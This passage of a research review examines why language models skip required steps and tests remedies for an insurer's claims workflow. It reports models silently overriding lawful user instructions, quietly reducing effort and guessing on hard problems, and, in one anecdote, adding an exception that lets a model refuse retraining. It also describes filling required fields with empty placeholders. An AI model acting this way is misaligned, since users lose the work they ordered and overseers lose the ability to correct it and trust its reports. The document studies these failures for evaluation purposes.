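These models date from 2024 and 2025. *MultiVerse* tested newer ones and found that procedural instructions were still among the three kinds that agents broke most often. But for one group of tasks, its annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed, so the reported failure rates may be higher than in everyday use.

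### Silent overrides

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) provides the most direct evidence that current models sometimes put their own judgment above an instruction. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, writing an HR policy or updating an internal API. A model could suggest changes as long as it kept them separate from the main draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered what the user had ordered without saying so.

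| Model | Silent overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 of 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 of 145 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models together | 71 of 1,595 | 4.5% |

Some runs were incomplete. Without them, the rates are 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2.

The two Claude models overrode 70.8% of legal requests and about two thirds of those in human resources, healthcare operations and finance, compared with 36.2% overall. These figures are rough because each area had only about 12 requests. But if the models were just losing track of instructions, we wouldn't expect the failures to cluster in sensitive areas.

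The study tests whether models change what the user asked for. It doesn't compare short prompts with long ones, so it can't show whether length makes overrides more common. An override rate also differs from a skip rate, because a model that softens a payment term changes the requested content rather than leaving out a step on the way to an answer.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives two even plainer examples of a model overriding its instructions. GPT-4o was told to report what a document claimed without checking or correcting it, but its summaries stated the opposite and gave no sign of the change.

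A model has little reason to object to a clause about burst pipes. To test whether the model is choosing to leave clauses out, the insurer could compare clauses that lead to a payment with clauses of the same length that exclude the loss. If the model omits the exclusions more often but still decides the claims correctly, it may be softening bad news for the customer. It may also omit them because exclusions are harder to apply, so the insurer should compare claims of similar difficulty.

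### Asking the model why

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models over 65 of their overrides, pushing back for up to four turns in each case. In 75.4% of cases, the model explicitly admitted substituting its own judgment. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

The admissions are weak evidence of the cause, because a model under repeated pressure may just be agreeing with the user. One control would be making the same accusation about drafts that followed the order. If the model also admitted to overriding the order in those drafts, its admissions would mean little.

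A model asked for its reasons may also have only the transcript to work from. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Opus 5.5 in an experiment on making models accept retraining. Opus added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. When Lundqvist pressed it on why, Opus replied that the notes and transcript "record no reason for it", then offered a likely one. This is a single anecdote, but the insurer could get the same kind of after-the-fact guess about a missing clause.

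Asking a different model is not a reliable way to tell whether a step was forgotten or left out on purpose. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers interfered with a model so that it wrote poems on the wrong topics, then asked three other models to diagnose the fault from transcripts. When the wrong topics followed a regular pattern, all three blamed an ordinary engineering bug. When the researchers shuffled the topics, all three called the fault deliberate. The diagnosis changed with the pattern of topics, although the researchers had caused the fault on purpose both times.

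### Doing less as the problem gets harder

A model may also stop working through a problem when the work becomes too demanding. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a set of rules for building strings of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce a particular string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, C becomes "t43" and D becomes "t51". Every string built from S must then start with "t43 t51". With hundreds of rules and strings of up to 50 symbols, finding the answer takes a systematic search.

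Models used fewer reasoning tokens as the problems became more complex, even though harder problems should need more reasoning, and they switched from working out a solution to guessing. Accuracy on the larger sets of rules fell almost to chance. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", because users of models such as o3 and o4-mini don't see the full reasoning and can't tell that the method has changed.

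None of this counts as skipping a required step, because the prompt allowed any reasoning strategy and required only a final "Yes" or "No". Adding rules also makes the prompt longer, so the results don't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. The results for the OpenAI models date from April and May 2025, so current models may do much better.

If the same thing happened with insurance claims, the model would leave out the calculation mainly on complicated claims and get many of the amounts wrong. The skip rate would rise, but the strict-lenient gap might not. A model that treats the calculation as unnecessary should instead skip it mainly on easy claims. Comparing easy and complicated claims can therefore help separate these explanations, although competing work would also be expected to cause more skips on complicated claims.

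Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek models on requests with several parts or a required length. GPT-4o gave five items when the prompt required at least eight, and wrote 326 words for an essay that was meant to be 1,000. It wrote 988 words when the prompt included an instruction to be thorough, so it was capable of the full length. But the same instruction made its response to the list request slightly shorter.

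The experiment used only three prompts, and the thorough version also ran at a higher temperature, so the added instruction may not explain the whole difference. The results also don't measure a strict-lenient gap, because a short list or essay is an incomplete answer rather than a correct answer with a missing step.

Ma and Liu also report two null results. They gave models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text in every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 correctly after 142 turns, and DeepSeek did after 200. This is evidence that models don't inevitably forget instructions in long conversations. But the models often restated the facts in their summaries, so the facts appeared again later in the conversation, and recalling a fact on request is easier than applying a rule unprompted.

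The other null result concerns whether a model holds back a better answer than the one it gives. On a puzzle about two trains, GPT-4o mini assigned a higher probability to its own answer than to a solution the researchers had written. Its own answer was correct, so it had no better one to hold back.

### Whether training teaches models to skip

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that get high rewards. If the reward depends only on the amount, "Answer: $2,700" gets the same reward as a response that also gives the clause and calculation. Some researchers infer that such training teaches models to skip steps.

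Shin presents a theorem about training that rewards a model's text without observing its actions. It shows that two models can earn the same reward even though one follows the user's procedure better. The paper concedes, however, that equal rewards alone don't determine which behaviour a model adopts, and adds two further causes of skipping: models give system-level instructions priority over the user's, and they have a convenient shortcut.

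The theorem also fits the insurer's case poorly. A reward based only on text can depend on whether a response contains a clause, though not on whether the model opened 50 files individually. The clause goes unrewarded only if the scoring ignores everything except the amount.

Rewarding only the final answer might encourage a model to write out its calculations, since working through a hard sum makes the right amount more likely, but it would give the model no such reason to copy a clause it has already found. If this kind of training causes the omissions, the model should omit the clause more often than the calculation on hard claims. This is another reason to publish a separate rate for each step.

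Shin cites the difference between recording reasons (97%) and masking personal data (4%) as evidence that models comply where training rewards it. This is plausible, but Shin didn't measure the reward for either step, and the tasks differ in other ways. Ma and Liu suggest that training for brevity explains the short responses in their study, but they didn't test this. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* points to priorities that models learn in alignment training, which is meant to make them helpful and safe. Its two reversed summaries show that GPT-4o overrode an instruction, but they don't show that training caused it to do so.

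None of the experiments that involved training tested whether answer-only rewards cause skipping. Shin tested a possible remedy by fine-tuning two small models in a pilot with 24 sessions. Afterwards, the models chose the required tool more often but did not complete the whole procedure more often. In Camassa and Shiller's study, an OLMo model followed instructions more often after training on people's preferences, so training with feedback doesn't always weaken instruction following.

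Direct tests of whether rewarding only the answer teaches skipping are hard to find. One such test would train three copies of the same small open-weight model on the same claims. The first copy would earn a reward for the right amount, and the second would earn it only if it also included the clause and calculation. The third would earn the same reward as the first, minus a small penalty for each token it writes. Researchers would measure skip rates on new claims before and after training. If rewarding only the answer teaches skipping, the first copy's skip rate should rise. If only the third copy's rate rises, the pressure to be brief is the more likely cause.

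## Reducing skipped steps and checking that the remedy worked

The insurer can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change the prompt, the output format and the software around the model. The table lists six remedies, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The estimates are for the 37,000-token prompt with the full policy and 30 worked claims.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Extra tokens per claim |
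|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction next to the claim | Position, lost influence | About 40 |
| Shorten, complete or drop the worked claims | Length, incomplete examples | Saves up to 10,000 |
| Require an output field for each step | The model treats the step as unnecessary | About 60 |
| Have the model plan first | Number of demands, long procedures | A few hundred |
| Split the task into separate calls | Competing work | A few hundred, or 27,000 if both calls include the policy |
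| Reject incomplete responses and retry | Any, after the fact | 37,000 per retry |

Some models may not need a remedy. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a standing rule and tested them up to 12 turns later. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the rule and completed the task every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 62.4% of the time. In 88.6% of failures across the seven models, the model could still restate the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so a larger context window would probably not have helped.

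### Repeating the instruction near the claim

Mittal tested a prompt that began with the formatting rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance was 90% to 100%, compared with 67% to 88% when the rule was part of a longer request. But the new prompts also dropped the original writing task, such as an essay, so the models had less to do. A separate experiment changed only the reminder, which raised average compliance by 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. Individual results ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, with ten prompts per combination.

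That reminder only told the model to follow "all" the instructions above. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared a generic reminder with a full restatement of the character the model was playing. The restatement worked slightly better, but the evidence is tentative. Repeating "Copy the applicable clause after 'Clause:'" would add only a few words to the insurer's prompt.

Developers can also repeat the whole prompt. Many models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a second copy lets them use the end of the prompt when processing its start. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports significant accuracy gains in 47 of 70 comparisons and no significant losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in only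 5 of 28 comparisons and reduced it in 1. The study used models from early 2025 and measured wrong answers, not skipped steps. Repeating the insurer's prompt would also add 37,000 tokens to every claim.

Stronger models may gain little from a better prompt. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a single rewrite of prompts with many instructions raised compliance by 11 points for the weakest model but barely changed it for strong models.

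### VerIFY and its long conversations

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) introduces VerIFY, a test from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University that compares several remedies in the same conversations. It uses 28 instructions that a program can check, such as "Start each response with the word 'Indeed'" or "Never use the letter 'q' in a response". The first user turn gives the instruction, trivia questions or everyday dialogue follow, and a final question tests whether the model still complies. Each instruction has ten final questions, five of them designed to tempt the model into breaking it.

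The filler replies are scripted. The researchers left them unchanged, edited them all to break the instruction, or edited them all to follow it. The table shows the compliance percentage at 10 and 50 turns with trivia as filler.

| Model | Unedited replies | Replies that break the instruction | Replies that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 → 34.6 | 16.1 → 13.6 | 67.9 → 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.0 → 56.1 | 54.6 → 42.5 | 77.1 → 63.6 |
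| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 → 37.9 | 30.4 → 11.8 | 70.7 → 65.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.5 → 49.3 | 58.9 → 16.1 | 83.2 → 77.5 |

Even when every earlier reply followed the instruction, a case Camassa and Shiller didn't test, compliance fell by 5 to 14 points. It still remained higher than with the other replies. The number of turns grew along with the text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Some of this compliance is accidental, because many replies happen to contain no "q". With unedited replies and no instruction, the models still "complied" about 35% of the time. The models are old, and the conversations are short by current standards, averaging under 5,000 tokens at 50 turns. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested newer models in 50-turn conversations and still found that accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns.

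Repeating the instruction in every user turn helped three of the four models. With unedited replies, average compliance rose from 54.9% to 66.4% for Llama 3 70B but stayed at 37.4% for Gemma 7B.

To compare remedies, Robinette and colleagues took conversations in which every reply followed the instruction and inserted one bad reply five turns before the end. When a program detected a bad reply, it applied a remedy. These are the average compliance rates in percent:

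| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| Repeat the instruction | 63.3 | 77.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the instruction | 63.1 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 86.3 |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 63.6 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| Explain, show a corrected reply and repeat the instruction | 53.7 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 84.8 |
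| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 61.0 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| Instruction Guided Attention | 41.0 | 83.1 | No result | No result |

Instruction Guided Attention, the researchers' own method, changes the model's internals. It calculates attention to the instruction separately from attention to everything else, then combines the two, giving the instruction 60% of the weight. The paper's reported gain of "up to 79%" comes from Gemma 2 27B, whose compliance rose by 36.7 percentage points, a 79% increase over its starting rate. Repeating the instruction raised that model's compliance by 31.2 points with about 30 extra tokens. On Gemma 7B, the attention method reduced compliance, mainly because the model evaded the question more often.

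Higher weights made Gemma 7B look more compliant but ruined its answers. At a weight of 80%, one reply passed the check by beginning with "Indeed", as required, but then just repeated a single irrelevant word.

### Shortening or dropping the examples

In VerIFY, earlier replies affected compliance more than repeating the instruction did. After 50 turns of bad replies, repeating the instruction in every turn raised Llama 3 70B's compliance only from 16.1% to 31.4%. The insurer should therefore add any missing steps to its worked claims before trying reminders.

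It can then try using fewer examples, since a summary and two examples did almost as well as 100 or more in the study by Honda and colleagues. But if every example is removed, the prompt no longer shows the step being done. In 50-turn conversations that never stated VerIFY's style instructions, Llama 3 70B followed them 58% of the time when earlier replies had followed them and 3% of the time when earlier replies were unedited. Two or three complete worked claims are a sensible starting point.

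### Requiring a field for each step

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break a required format, so it can force the model to produce a "clause" field and a "calculation" field. Developers often worry that this makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show mathematically that it need not. When the decoder blocks some tokens, the remaining ones become proportionally more likely. For a right answer that fits the format:

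> probability with the constraint = probability without it ÷ Z

Blocking forbidden tokens divides the right answer's probability by Z, the product of the allowed tokens' shares of the total probability at each token of that answer. Z can't exceed 1, so blocking can't make the right answer less likely. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 72% of the time and, at one point in that answer, puts 10% of its probability on a forbidden token. Blocking that token raises the figure to 72% ÷ 0.9 = 80%.

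The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same, but asking for a format can change the reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

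*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Constrained decoding caused most of the loss, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. The effect varies so much between models that the insurer has to measure it on its own model.

The order of the fields probably matters too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) forced GPT-4o mini, an older model, to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call. The model filled in the call without reasoning first, and accuracy fell to 10%. Putting the calculation field before the answer field at least lets the model work through the problem before it answers.

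None of these studies measured skipped steps, and a model can still fill a required field with just "see policy". *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of a similar failure in small models, which can give a wrong answer in a valid format.

A stricter field could accept only clause numbers that exist in the policy, and the insurer's software could then insert the wording. Nguyen and colleagues call such restrictions validity constraints and report gains of up to 17.4% from them. The stricter field would rule out invented clauses and "see policy", but the model could still choose the storm clause for a burst pipe.

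### Planning first

A plan could help a model keep track of many steps, but RIFT, a test made of quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!*, illustrates the limits of planning. Each prompt contains 10 to 300 questions, and each question ends with an instruction about which one to answer next. "Linear" prompts go through the questions in order, while "jumping" prompts send the model back and forth.

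*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) describes the first phase, which used six open-source models. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, answered 84.8% of the questions correctly when asked one at a time, 55.1% in linear prompts and 13.9% in jumping prompts. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were answers to a different question in the prompt. When a model skips a question, its later answers can move out of position, so correct answers count as wrong.

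Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, a thesis on the second phase, tried to repair the jumping prompts. It compared four families of prompt:

- **Current:** the original prompt, as a baseline.
- **Plan-first:** the model plans before it answers.
- **Explicit-path:** the prompt supplies the order of the questions.
- **Generate-path:** the model works out the order itself.

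The structured prompts raised coverage, the share of required questions the model attempted, from about 21% to about 90%. Accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. If coverage and accuracy are both shares of all the questions, the model got about a quarter of its attempts right with the structured prompts. Model-generated paths outperformed supplied paths in the same format by about 17%.

For the insurer, the equivalent would be that nearly every response includes a clause and a calculation, but many of them are wrong or lack substance. A remedy can get the model to include a step without doing it properly, and counting filled fields would make that remedy look successful.

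Planning can also reduce performance. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to write out the rules currently in force before each answer. Its list was correct only 0.3% of the time, and its success rate fell by 19 points. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), Li, Yu and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that explicit reasoning can significantly reduce instruction following. Reasoning helped in Camassa and Shiller's tests, so its effect seems to depend on the task and the model.

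### Splitting the task into separate calls

Splitting a task into separate calls lets the model do one part at a time. In *The Format Tax*, Qwen3-32B's writing scored 6.8 points lower when the model had to write directly in LaTeX, a document format. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text to LaTeX in a second call, the loss was 0.5 points.

Two calls don't always score higher than one structured response. On a word puzzle in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 60.4% with two calls and 41.9% with one structured response, but Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% with two calls and 78.4% with one.

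If the insurer's first call produces the amount and the second writes the calculation, the model may invent a calculation to fit that amount. It is safer for the first call to find the clause and the second to calculate the amount from the clause and the claim. The second call then doesn't need the 40-page policy, though any mistake in the choice of clause will carry over into it.

### Rejecting and retrying

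A program can return any response that fails the step detector to the model, with a list of what is missing. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested a related method that improves responses after the model has written them. It raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten.

If retries were independent, a skip rate of 37.8% would fall to 14.3% after one retry and 5.4% after two. But some claims probably cause repeated skips, so the real improvement would be smaller.

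Retrying also increases the share of responses that pass the check without completing every step. Suppose 62% of responses are complete, 30% lack a step and 8% have "see policy" in place of a step, and the program checks only that each field contains some text. If it retries until every response passes, the share with "see policy" in place of a step rises from 8% to 8 ÷ 70 = 11.4%.

### Checking two remedies on the insurance claims

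Suppose the insurer reruns the same 500 claims with the long prompt, once with the instruction repeated next to the claim and once with required fields. The figures in this example are invented. The scores come from the full step detector, which checks for the wording of the clause and an actual calculation.

| | Before | Instruction repeated | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount, all steps | 301 | 415 | 310 |
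| Right amount, step missing or empty | 129 | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong amount, all steps | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| Wrong amount, step missing or empty | 60 | 15 | 58 |
| **Some text for both steps** | 62.2% | 93.0% | 100% |
| **Lenient accuracy** | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 60.2% | 83.0% | 62.0% |
| **Skip rate** | 37.8% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| **Empty steps in 100 filled responses read by hand** | 0 | 0 | 36 |
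| **Extra tokens per claim** | – | About 60 | About 70 |

Repeating the instruction passes. Strict accuracy rises by 22.8 points (95% interval about ±5 points), and the skip rate falls by about as much as filled steps rise. Lenient accuracy hardly changes, although with 500 claims the insurer can't rule out a loss of about 3 points.

The required fields only appear to reduce skipping. In the hand-read sample, 36 of the 100 responses contain entries such as "see policy" or "deductible applied", which fill a field without showing the step. A program that checks only for text would miss these, because every response now has text for both steps. Strict accuracy rose by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

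Repeating the instruction for every claim, the remedy that worked, adds only about 30,000 tokens over the 500 claims. It produces 114 more responses that are both correct and complete, which is about 260 added tokens for each. Retrying all 189 incomplete responses once would have taken about 7 million tokens. Repeating the instruction and retrying only the 35 responses that still lack a step would use about 1.3 million.

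To find out whether the remedy reduced the length effect, the insurer also has to test it with the short prompt. If the strict-lenient gap with that prompt is 1.6 points, the length effect has fallen from 24.0 points to 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4 points. If the insurer tried several remedies on these claims and kept the best, some of that remedy's lead may be luck, so the insurer should repeat the comparison on 500 new claims before relying on the result.
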